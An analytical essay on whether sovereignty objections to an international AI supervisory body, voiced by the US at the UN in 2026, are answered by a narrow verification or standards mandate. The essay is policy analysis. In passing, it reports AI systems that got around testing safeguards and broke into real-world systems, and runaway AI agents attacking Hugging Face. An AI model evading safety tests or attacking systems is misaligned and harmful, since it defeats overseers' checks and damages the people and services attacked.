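# Sovereignty objections to an international body for supervising AI, and whether a narrow technical mandate answers them

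## The proposals for supervising AI internationally, and who rejects them

An international supervisory body for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an organisation that states create to assess, monitor, regulate or restrain the development of AI systems. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which very few places have the means to build. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, according to the first report of a United Nations (UN) scientific panel, summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If either country stayed out, the body would have much less to supervise.

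The US government rejects an international body for supervising AI, partly on grounds of sovereignty, meaning a state's authority over its own territory and its freedom from outside authority it has not accepted. Some supporters reply that the body could have a narrow technical mandate. It would check compliance with rules that states had already agreed to, or work only on science, measurement and standards, and in either case governments would still do the governing. Whether this answers the objection depends a good deal on what each side is proposing or refusing.

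The disagreement became public at the UN in New York in September 2026. On 22 September, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control for" AI. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) gives this spoken wording. The list of quotations in Tulsa Today's *President Trump At The UN* (2026) has "scheme of control for", which means the same. Trump also announced that US documents would from then on call the technology "super intelligence", so when American officials use that term, they mean existing AI as well as any future system beyond human ability.

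His speech gave three reasons, only the first of which is about sovereignty. He refused any authority above the state ("There is no global government", he said). He also dismissed warnings about AI as coming from the people who had warned about global warming, and he described a race with China that the United States was leading and had to win. A body with a modest mandate would still seem pointless to someone who doubts the danger, and harmful to someone who thinks it would slow the leading country down.

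Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, focused more on self-government when he addressed the Security Council the next day. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*, and urged other countries to legislate for their own people, as Americans would for theirs. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he also rejects "a global regulator" but accepts international dialogue as such.

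### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The day before Trump spoke, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability (at cyberattack, for example) that trigger a response.

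The statement's official page lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries at the launch. Press counts range from more than 20 to more than 30, and InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports 22 countries. The statement stayed open for endorsement, which may explain some of the higher figures. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

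The call commits nobody to much. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it founds no agency and specifies no thresholds, so governments would have to negotiate both. The organisers also did not ask for a pause in development. Stubb told reporters that he personally would like a new institution within the UN, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but InfoCom reports that he left the form open to avoid some governments' reservations about the UN. Trump did not name the call in the passages of his speech that the press quoted, although The Irish Times observed that the call sounds something like the scheme he was warning against.

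Some critics think the call does too little. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the European Union and the US government could already use existing law to hold the leading developers to account, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions.

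### Why supervise across borders at all

One argument for international supervision is that the risks of AI cross borders. People in one country can use a model built by a company in another, and an AI system that acts over the internet can do damage wherever it finds a weakness. A government that regulates its own companies strictly therefore covers only part of the risk to its citizens. In Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres likewise holds that national measures alone fall short. The leaders who signed the Finnish-Norwegian call point to recent AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real-world systems. InfoCom connects this with the 2026 attack by runaway AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The argument does establish that one country's law is not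 enough, but it is less clear that an international organisation is needed. States could instead align their national laws and warn one another of incidents, which is roughly what Kratsios and Spielkamp favour, though they hold opposing positions.

The other argument is about distrust, which an outside body could address more easily than any government could alone. Suppose two rivals would both prefer that neither rush ahead with a dangerous system, but each fears above all being the only one to hold back. Neither will rely on the other's promise without a way to check it, and inspectors whom both accept could provide that check. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that Guterres drew the comparison with US-Soviet talks during the Cold War. Staff of competing AI laboratories made a related request in a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.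 It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The letter drew more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). But the argument applies only if the rivals want mutual restraint, and a government that wants to race and expects to win has no use for inspectors.

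### Where governments stand

The United States rejected global governance of AI before the September speeches. In February 2026 Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*, because bureaucratic oversight and centralised control would hold back adoption. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, offered other countries an alternative he called "innovation sovereignty". According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he measures a country's sovereignty by its ability to contribute to the next breakthroughs, which is different from freedom from outside authority. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims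 any licensing. Trump also agreed with President Xi Jinping on a hotline for high-risk AI incidents, though he preferred not to "integrate" further while the United States was leading.

China takes a friendlier view of the UN. It did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian call, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". Under consensus, any government, including China's, can block what it dislikes. China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and if that is accurate, it would supervise little.

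Singapore's prime minister signed the call, and a few days later its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further, suggesting that the UN consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, comparable to its approach to climate change. In a framework convention, states first agree on general aims and procedures, then negotiate detailed obligations in separate agreements. The Irish Times also quotes him as saying that the world may need an institution to do for AI what existing bodies do for common technical standards in other fields.

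These groups overlap. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, in June 2026, and their leaders signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September. Many governments also have other priorities. When the UN consulted before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help in acquiring and using the technology. Most other participants put safety first.

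*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November, governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. President Emmanuel Macron of France later said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the "Paris Call for AI Security", apparently the same text. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. National authorities would then put pressure on companies, without any new body.

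Macron made the remark in a video message to a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, which the UN and the Barbadian government co-hosted. There Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to dpa-AFX, he argued that "we need a common foundation for AI safety" and warned that power is passing from states to a small number of companies and people. If he is right, governments are already losing authority, whether or not they set up a supervisory body. He wants countries to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His call starts a negotiation at most, and it leaves open whether the framework would include an institution.

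### A scale of functions

"International oversight" can mean anything from a yearly report to a power of veto over new models, so it helps to separate the functions a body could have. Take a rule that no company may release a frontier model until outsiders have tested whether it helps people make biological weapons. In rising order of authority, a body could:

1. **Assess the science.** It publishes what researchers know about whether models give such help. Governments may ignore it.
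2. **Set standards.** It writes a common test method, which states and companies adopt if they choose.
3. **Verify agreed rules.** States have made the rule themselves. The body collects information to check whether a company ran the test before release, and reports what it found.
4. **Judge compliance.** It issues the formal finding that a party has or has not broken the rule.
5. **Make rules or license.** It decides which tests are compulsory, or no company may release a model without its permission.
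6. **Enforce.** It makes a violator stop or pay.

A technical-only body goes no further than standards. A verification-limited body also checks whether states comply with rules they have made, but it does not make rules or impose penalties itself. Designs differ on whether such a body also formally finds states in breach, and three existing organisations often cited in this debate show the range. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material and sites to check that states do not divert civil programmes to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty banning chemical weapons by checking that states destroy their stocks and by inspecting chemical plants. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), still only a preparatory commission because its treaty is not in force, runs a worldwide network of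 sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The CTBTO supplies data and leaves states to decide what an event was, whereas the IAEA's governing board can itself find a state in breach.

The scale ranks the proposals by authority, not by intrusiveness. An inspector who cannot forbid anything may still need to see more of a company's secrets than a licensing office that reads applications.

Campaigners made two appeals in 2025. In September, more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and experts asked for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, as Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a call to prohibit superintelligence, here meaning a system well beyond human ability, until it has strong public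 support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

| Proposal | What it would do | Highest function |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel (already at work) | Report on the evidence, without policy recommendations | Assess the science |
| Singapore's suggestions | Open a framework convention; perhaps add an institution for technical standards | Set standards, with later rules left open |
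| Finnish-Norwegian call | Explore an institution that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states | Verify agreed rules |
| Red-lines letter of 2025 | Have states agree on limits that someone can check | Verify agreed rules |
| Stubb's preferred IAEA-like agency | Inspect, and perhaps rule on breaches | Judge compliance, if it copies the IAEA |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Ban development until its conditions hold | Enforce, by implication; it names no body |
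| Bridgetown call | Begin talks on a risk management framework | Undecided |

Some of these classifications are debatable. In the Finnish-Norwegian text, the institution would "enable" verification, which could mean only supplying tools and methods to national inspectors, but in cash.ch's German summary it would set binding standards and carry out inspections. The power to convene states is also hard to classify. A meeting binds nobody, but somebody has to determine that a model has crossed the threshold, and that could come close to a judgment on the company that built the model and the state that allowed it.

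None of the governments' proposals in the table would create a body that licenses models or punishes anyone. If the United States objected only to a global regulator, its objection would not apply to most of the proposals. But Kratsios spoke of drift, and a body's place on the scale could change in the twenty years after states create it.

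## What sovereignty means and which parts of it a supervisory body touches

At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios advised other governments not to join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). To avoid both objections, a body with a narrow mandate would need to have a practical effect without requiring states to sacrifice self-determination. Whether it can depends on what a state would give up, and people use the word sovereignty for at least five different things. A supervisory body could reduce one of them while leaving the others unchanged or even strengthening them.

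### Five senses of the word

Four of the senses come from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, in *Sovereignty* (1999).

International legal sovereignty is the standing a state has when other states recognise it as independent. It makes the state their formal equal and is the basis for its diplomats' immunity. A state would lose it if the others withdrew recognition, or if it could no longer make treaties in its own name. None of the AI proposals would come close to causing either.

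Westphalian sovereignty, named after the European peace settlement of 1648, means that outsiders are excluded from the structures of authority inside a state. A state loses some of it when an outside body makes a decision on its territory that its own officials would otherwise make, such as whether a company may release an AI model. This is true even if the state invited that body in.

*Sovereignty*, a review of the book of the same title, gives Krasner's definition of domestic sovereignty, which covers both how a state formally organises political authority and "the ability of public authorities to exercise effective control" within its borders. A government that cannot find out what its AI companies are training, or cannot stop them, has lost some of that control without any foreign involvement. Guterres's warning that power is passing from states to a few companies concerns domestic sovereignty.

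Interdependence sovereignty is a government's ability to regulate what crosses its borders, including information, goods, people, pollutants and capital. A country loses it when, for example, its government cannot keep out a dangerous foreign model or an attack by AI agents running abroad.

Many democratic critics rely on popular self-government, which is not on Krasner's list. People have it to the extent that they can vote out whoever makes their laws. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway (2007), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, discusses a group of American lawyers, the "New Sovereigntists", who object to international delegation on these grounds. One of them, John Yoo, warned against transferring rulemaking to international organisations "that lack American openness and accountability". Kratsios made a similar point in Delhi when he said that AI governance concerns the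 needs of particular people "and so it must be local". Popular self-government differs from Westphalian sovereignty, since a dictatorship can exclude all foreign authority and still give its people no say.

A state can also have one of the other kinds of sovereignty without another. In his essay *Recognition*, Krasner points to failed states that every other government recognises although their own governments control very little. A state can also give up some of one kind to gain more of another. Curtis Bradley and Judith Kelley observe in *The Concept of International Delegation* (2008) that an international body can help governments control what crosses their borders, and through that what happens at home.

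The newer phrase "AI sovereignty" usually has more to do with a country's capability than with its freedom from outside authority. How many chips a country has doesn't determine whether it takes orders from outside. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. For Kratsios, "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's own people, and he offered American exports as the way to get it. An international limit on training would reduce a country's AI capability, but so would the same limit in a national law.

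### A promise, a delegation and a pooled decision

Suppose several governments agree that nobody will train a model using more than a fixed amount of compute, or computing work. This is only a promise, because each government applies the limit at home and nobody outside gains any authority. If the governments also let an agency's staff inspect data centres, they have delegated, which in Bradley and Kelley's usage means that two or more states authorise an international body to decide or act. If the governments let two-thirds of the parties lower the limit for everybody, they have pooled their authority. Governments still decide, but the others can outvote any one of them.

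Bradley and Kelley count pooling as a type of delegation, because even a state with a seat on the deciding council has given that council a power it may use against the state. Other scholars separate the two because pooling involves no independent staff with their own aims. The distinction is useful here because objections to delegation are about international officials, while objections to pooling are about other governments.

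States commonly delegate authority, often in mild forms. Using data from the UN's collection of treaties, Koremenos (2008) found in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* that almost half of international agreements delegate something, most often the settlement of disputes. The authority need not be binding, so an organisation that may only publish advice still exercises a delegated power. A summit where leaders only talk involves almost no delegation, which fits the US government's willingness to accept international dialogue on AI while rejecting a regulator.

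Political scientists use the term "sovereignty costs" for what a state gives up. In a passage that Hathaway quotes, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal say these costs range from "simple differences in outcome on particular issues", through the loss of authority over a whole field, to deeper encroachments. Hathaway finds the lower end too broad, because every rule with any effect would then have a sovereignty cost. She prefers to count only reductions in a state's autonomy, and infers that an agreement without delegation probably has little or no sovereignty cost.

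That conclusion seems hasty for AI. A bare promise to stop training frontier models would restrict the United States far more than a permanent agency that publishes test results. Hathaway's measure is about who decides, which is the right question about self-government, but a government considering a treaty will also ask how much freedom of action it is giving up.

According to Bradley and Kelley, a state that delegates to an international body gives up more sovereignty if the body's decisions are binding, its mandate is vague, states have little control over its staff and budget, or leaving is hard. The loss is especially large in security, which concerns the survival of the state. It also differs between members. The Dominican Republic and Iran may formally accept the same restrictions from the IAEA, but Iran gives up much more because the Dominican Republic was never going to develop nuclear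 weapons. In this one respect the United States, with its large lead in computing power, would be in Iran's position under an AI agreement. Most signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call would be closer to the Dominican Republic's position.

### The argument from consent

Supporters of international bodies usually reply that a state uses its sovereignty, rather than losing it, when it freely makes a treaty. The classic authority is a dispute over the English steamship *Wimbledon*. In March 1921 the ship, on charter to a French company, arrived at the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Russia and turned the ship away. But the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of every nation with which it was at peace. Germany argued that it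 could not have signed away its rights as a neutral, because they were an essential part of its sovereignty.

In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected the argument that a state abandons its sovereignty when it enters into a treaty. The court accepted that a treaty restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

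For an AI body, the argument would run as follows:

1. No treaty binds a state that has not agreed to it.
2. When a state agrees, it uses its own authority, much as it does when it passes a law.
3. If the state can withdraw, the body has authority over it only for as long as the state allows.
4. So a body that gets all its powers from a treaty takes no sovereignty from its members.

Hathaway accepts most of this, and she gives the power to withdraw even more weight than the original consent. She also thinks that states often bind themselves because others will do the same only if they do. A state that wants its rivals to show restraint may have no easier way to get it.

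The strength of the argument depends on which sense of sovereignty is meant. The judges' sentence is about the capacity to make treaties, so it concerns international legal sovereignty, and it seems right about that. It is a much weaker answer to objections based on Westphalian sovereignty, because an outsider with authority inside a country is still an outsider after the country has agreed to it. *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, an article on the judgment, says that the court "managed to circumvent the tension" between treaties and sovereignty, which is a fair description. The case is also an awkward example of free choice, because Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power.

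The judgment offers some comfort to states wary of vague mandates. The Permanent Court of International Justice was willing to read a clause limiting sovereignty narrowly when its meaning was in doubt, though not against its plain terms. A government that wants a body's mandate to stay narrow therefore has a reason to insist on precise wording.

### What consent leaves open

Critics reply that the "state" that consents is a particular government at a particular time. In the United States, the president and two-thirds of the Senate can make a treaty without the House of Representatives, which must approve ordinary laws, and some agreements need only the president. A government could therefore obtain a policy that its own legislature would have refused. *Medellin and the Future*, an article on a US Supreme Court case about the effect of international rulings, argues that delegation raises problems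 of democratic accountability, and favours a stricter legal standard that helps ensure the legislature's consent is actual and deliberate. Hathaway regards the lack of legislative consent as a fault in national procedure, which countries can fix by sending such agreements through the same process as ordinary laws. That seems a good partial answer, but it doesn't help voters who later change their minds.

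A treaty still binds a country after the government that made it has left office, and even after a revolution. Hathaway counts 261 entirely new constitutions since 1960 among the 187 states that had a constitutional regime when she wrote. National laws also outlast the governments that pass them, but a new parliament can repeal a law by itself, while it needs a right of withdrawal to leave a treaty lawfully. Governments may want to leave an AI treaty early. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments' views of the risks and benefits of AI to change faster than their views in other fields, and treats preserving sovereignty as one test of a good agreement.

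Even where a treaty allows withdrawal, a state that leaves may damage its reputation or lose other benefits of membership. A government that left an agreement limiting AI would also give its rivals reason to suspect that it meant to exceed the limit. Making it easier to leave would strengthen the argument from consent, but it would weaken the argument from distrust, because a promise that anyone can drop without consequence will not reassure a distrustful rival.

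Governments still do not know in advance what a body will decide, which Hathaway considers perhaps the main source of tension between delegation and sovereignty. Her example is the European Court of Justice, which ruled that European law overrides national law and that individuals can rely on it in national courts. She cites Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell, who emphasise that the founding treaty provided for neither rule and that member governments had declared their opposition. She also cites Andrew Moravcsik, who attributes European integration to choices that national leaders made for their own reasons.

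Hathaway answers that governments usually want a body to have some independence, because they create it to take decisions they cannot foresee or would rather not take themselves. She concedes that this argument does not cover powers that nobody expected. That concern is greatest for a body that interprets or makes rules. A body that only reads instruments has less room to surprise its members, though it can still ask to see things they did not expect.

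### Four hard cases

A government that ratifies a treaty letting inspectors into data centres may, some years later, not want a particular visit. Existing treaties already create this situation. Under the convention banning anti-personnel landmines, a majority of the states present and voting can send a fact-finding mission, and the state concerned must, with some limits, grant access to all areas under its control. Bradley and Kelley accept that physical intrusion of this kind may reduce a state's autonomy. Consent makes the visit lawful, but the government can no longer refuse it, which is a real loss of Westphalian sovereignty. The loss is limited because the inspectors observe and give no orders. The effect on popular self-government is also modest, provided that the legislature approved both the rule and the inspections.

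**A limit tightened by majority vote.** The Montreal Protocol, which controls ozone-depleting substances, works roughly this way. As Hathaway describes it, two-thirds of the parties can change which substances it controls and how strictly, and the change binds those that voted against it. If an AI treaty had the same procedure, a vote could make a training run unlawful in the United States although no American official had agreed to the new limit. The United States would have consented only to the procedure. Of the four cases, this one gives the democratic critics their best argument against a body that their own country has joined.

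The treaty could instead bind only those states that accept a change, as the World Trade Organization usually does with amendments. But then the country with the most compute could ignore a tighter limit. Requiring unanimity protects a state from new restrictions, but it also keeps the state under old ones for as long as any other party refuses to relax them.

Suppose an international panel finds, in a report with no legal force, that a company's model is easy to misuse, and customers leave. Even this might count as a sovereignty cost under the broadest version of Abbott and Snidal's definition, since the outcome is different. But it is hard to see what authority the state has lost, because its government can still permit the model and a newspaper could have had the same effect. Still, Bradley and Kelley insist that reports without legal force can put real pressure on governments. They mention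 the UN committee on torture, which drew wide attention in 2006 when it called on the United States to close the detention centre at Guantanamo Bay.

A report becomes a matter of sovereignty when another rule gives it consequences. Finke considers an agreement that would relax its limit on AI only after a council of experts approved. Governments might disagree with the council about how to weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI, and he expects them to see the need for its approval as a limit on their sovereignty. The council would only give its opinion of the risk, but under the agreement that opinion would determine whether the limit could be relaxed.

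A treaty creates no legal obligations for a state that has not consented to it, but a state that never joined may have little choice but to comply if it cannot otherwise buy chips. Hathaway discusses Lloyd Gruber's claim that Mexico entered the North American Free Trade Agreement because a deal between the United States and Canada would have left it worse off outside. She doubts that the facts were so simple, but she uses the case to ask when pressure makes consent invalid. Building on the philosopher Robert Nozick, she answers that an offer becomes a coercive threat if refusing it would leave a state worse off than it ought to be. By that test, Mexico's consent was valid because it had no right to stop its neighbours from making a deal.

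By that test, much depends on whether a country has a claim to buy advanced chips. If members of the agreement merely decline to sell, the excluded country probably has no such claim. A single government can also refuse to sell, without any international body. Kratsios told his Indian hosts that the previous US administration's export rules had placed countries like theirs in a second tier. Cutting off food or ordinary trade would look much more like a threat. Krasner writes that unequal power makes coercion an option among states. A treaty does not change that.

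Even if nobody has coerced it, a country outside the body has a strong complaint about self-government, because its people would live under rules that other governments made and on which their own had no vote. The consent argument is weakest for such a country. The United States is unlikely to be in this position, since American companies design many of the most advanced chips.

### Which functions touch which senses

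A supervisory body might have six functions, from assessing the science to enforcement. A definition by the philosopher Thomas Pogge, which Hathaway quotes, suggests that the larger losses of sovereignty begin when the body judges compliance. Pogge defines being sovereign over people as having unsupervised and irrevocable authority to lay down rules for them, judge whether they comply, enforce the rules, or act on their behalf. This list includes judging compliance but not publishing research, suggesting standards or collecting information. A body that judges compliance is still not sovereign in Pogge's sense if its members supervise it and can leave, but it holds one of the powers that sovereigns normally keep for themselves.

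The table applies to a state that has joined through its ordinary legislative process and can withdraw. The possible gains also depend on whether the countries with the leading AI companies have joined.

| Function | International legal | Westphalian | Domestic | Interdependence | Popular self-government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | No effect | No effect | Possible gain from better information | Possible gain from early warnings | No effect, unless a treaty attaches consequences to the findings |
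| Set standards | No effect | No effect while adoption is voluntary | Possible gain from ready-made tests | Possible gain in checking foreign models | Some pressure to adopt rules written elsewhere |
| Verify agreed rules | No effect | Some loss, larger if inspectors enter the country | Possible gain in knowing what companies do | Gain from evidence about foreign developers | Small loss: a later government cannot lawfully refuse inspection while it remains a member |
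| Judge compliance | No effect | Loss: outsiders rule on the state's conduct | Little direct effect | Gain if the finding restrains others | Loss: voters cannot overturn the finding |
| Make rules or license | No effect | Large loss | Loss of the final say over companies at home | Gain in control over foreign models, loss of discretion over the state's own exports | Large loss, especially where a majority can outvote the state |
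| Enforce | No effect in the usual forms | Large loss if the body acts inside the country, smaller if other states only withhold trade | Loss if the body acts against companies directly | Gain if others comply, loss if the state is the target | Large loss if voters cannot stop the penalty |

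## The argument that supervising AI leads to global control

A government could give an international agency some authority over its data centres and remain independent in everything else. Critics who speak of global control expect a worse outcome, an authority over AI that countries cannot refuse or voters remove, and that perhaps governs much else.

Critics who expect AI supervision to lead to global control give two different reasons. In the intent version, the people who ask for supervision want control and use safety as a pretext. In the structural version, those people may be sincere, but a body strong enough to supervise AI would acquire that control anyway.

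Michael Kratsios has made both the argument about motives and the structural one. In September 2025 he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025), which attributes an aim to the bodies themselves. In Delhi five months later, he said that obsessions with risk become "excuses for bureaucratic management and centralization" and raise the danger of "tyrannical control". The word "excuses" suggests bad faith, but the rest of the remark is about consequences, which don't depend on motive. His later warning that dialogue could drift towards global governance is purely structural, because an institution can drift that way even if none of its founders wanted it to.

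### Safety as a pretext

Trump came close to the intent version of the argument at the UN, when he dismissed warnings about AI because of who was giving them. According to Mint, he also blames that group for what he calls the Russia hoax.

Someone who used safety as a pretext, unlike someone who feared the technology, would probably ask for powers that had little to do with the danger, exempt their own side, and lose interest in any remedy that gave them no authority. Private documents in which they admitted the plan would be even stronger evidence. Neither Trump nor Kratsios offered any such evidence in the passages the press quoted.

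Most of the public evidence goes against this argument. The leaders who signed the Finnish-Norwegian call did not found an agency or claim any powers for one. At the Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and a system for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Each request addresses a danger he described, and his own company would have to comply. He may still have a commercial motive. Kratsios said in Delhi that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents", and a large company can usually afford to follow safety rules that would ruin a small competitor. That is a good reason to examine particular rules, but protecting a company's market share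 is very different from planning a world government.

The technology investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, has a theory in which the supporters' sincerity hardly matters. He presents it through the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition deceives and rules the world before its end. In older stories the Antichrist wins people over with hypnotic speeches, which Thiel finds unconvincing. In a transcript from the Hoover Institution, he instead explains the Antichrist's rise by the fear of apocalyptic weapons, which people before 1945 could not have imagined on the same scale. He mentions the slogan "One world or none", the title of a 1946 book by atomic scientists and others who wanted international control of the bomb.

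Thiel applies the theory to AI as well. In an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in The New World, he calls one-world governance the "default political solution" to existential risks and asks people to count a "one-world totalitarian state" among those risks. The investor Joe Lonsdale, a sympathetic reader, quotes the next step of the argument in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, which is that the ruler of such a state would take over by talking about existential risk "nonstop" and demanding regulation. Thiel worries about what frightened people will accept, whether or not their fears are well founded.

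This is a plausible account of how people might come to accept a world state, but it is weak evidence that they will. Governments and populations feared nuclear war for decades after 1945 and never created a world state. Fortune (2026), discussing Thiel's essay in the religious journal First Things, also objects that his Antichrist, a leader who speaks of safety and harmonises regulation, describes "everyone who wants to regulate Peter Thiel". That is a fair point about his interests, but it has the same weakness as Trump's remark about the people who warn of AI. People's motives don't determine whether they are right about a danger or whether an institution they build will later do harm.

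### The structural version

Nobody in the debate seems to have set out the structural version in full, but the critics supply most of its parts. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Supervision that works must reach everywhere that someone could build dangerous AI.
2. A body with that reach has power over states, companies and individuals.
3. The body's mandate will expand and will not shrink.
4. No electorate can remove the body, and no state can safely leave it.
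5. Therefore, supervising AI amounts to global control.

The evidence that bears on this argument includes where developers can build dangerous AI, what powers an inspectorate needs, and what happened to earlier bodies and the states that left them, but not anyone's motives.

### How far supervision must reach

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is not a critic of global governance, makes the best case for worldwide reach in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably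 stop individuals from carrying out illegal acts, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would only delay the discovery, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the world. He expects the public to support surveillance of everybody after a few cities had been destroyed. He imagines each person wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, software that flags suspicious behaviour, and officers who can send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.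 He argues that with a weapon of comparable power, even one state that failed to control its citizens would be unacceptable. He compares a state that refused to control them out of respect for personal freedom to a failed state that shelters pirates.

Bostrom and the critics therefore agree that some technologies could be controlled only by a system that covered the whole world, but they draw different conclusions. Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that the more probable it is, the more reason there is to strengthen global governance, and he leaves a full account of the drawbacks to others. Someone who fears world government more than such technologies could read the same argument as a warning about where controlling them leads.

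But AI may not be like the easy bomb. Bostrom separates dangers that any individual could cause from dangers that arise between powerful states, such as a weapon that creates a strong incentive to strike first, and he mentions AI as a possible source of such a weapon. That kind of danger calls for agreement and inspection among the states that have the technology, rather than cameras worn by citizens. Because so much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, inspectors in a few countries could cover most of the largest training runs. Bostrom also accepts that targeted measures can give partial protection. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not every laboratory needs its own machine.

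A critic can reply that this concentration may not last. As chips and methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given ability, so a rule about the largest data centres covers less of the danger each year unless inspectors also cover smaller ones. Companies also publish some models for anyone to download, after which no inspector can find every copy. Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council that when AI agents attacked the company, its staff used a Chinese model in the defence because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. He concluded that the world needs open-source AI "more than ever to defend itself" (Mint, *AI at UNGA 2026*, 2026). A body that tried to control every downloadable model would indeed need enormous reach.

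How far supervision must reach depends on the rule it enforces. A permanent ban on a dangerous ability would probably need to cover every country and, eventually, quite small computers. A several-year limit on the largest training runs would not need to reach that far, and it could still be useful if it gave researchers time to make the systems safer.

### From reach to power

Bostrom's remedy for the first-strike danger shows why critics associate an international body's reach with power. He suggests that a global institution order all nuclear weapons dismantled and inspect with "whatever level of intrusiveness is necessary" to make sure nobody rebuilds them. Alternatively, the institution could keep its own arsenal, which would make any government wary of its inspections.

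But an inspector's access to information is different from the power to give orders. In Bostrom's surveillance system, the officer who watches the screens can also send the police. If the officer could only write reports, the tag would still gravely invade its wearer's privacy, but the wearer could ignore instructions. Similarly, an agency could know about every large data centre in the world without being able to switch one off.

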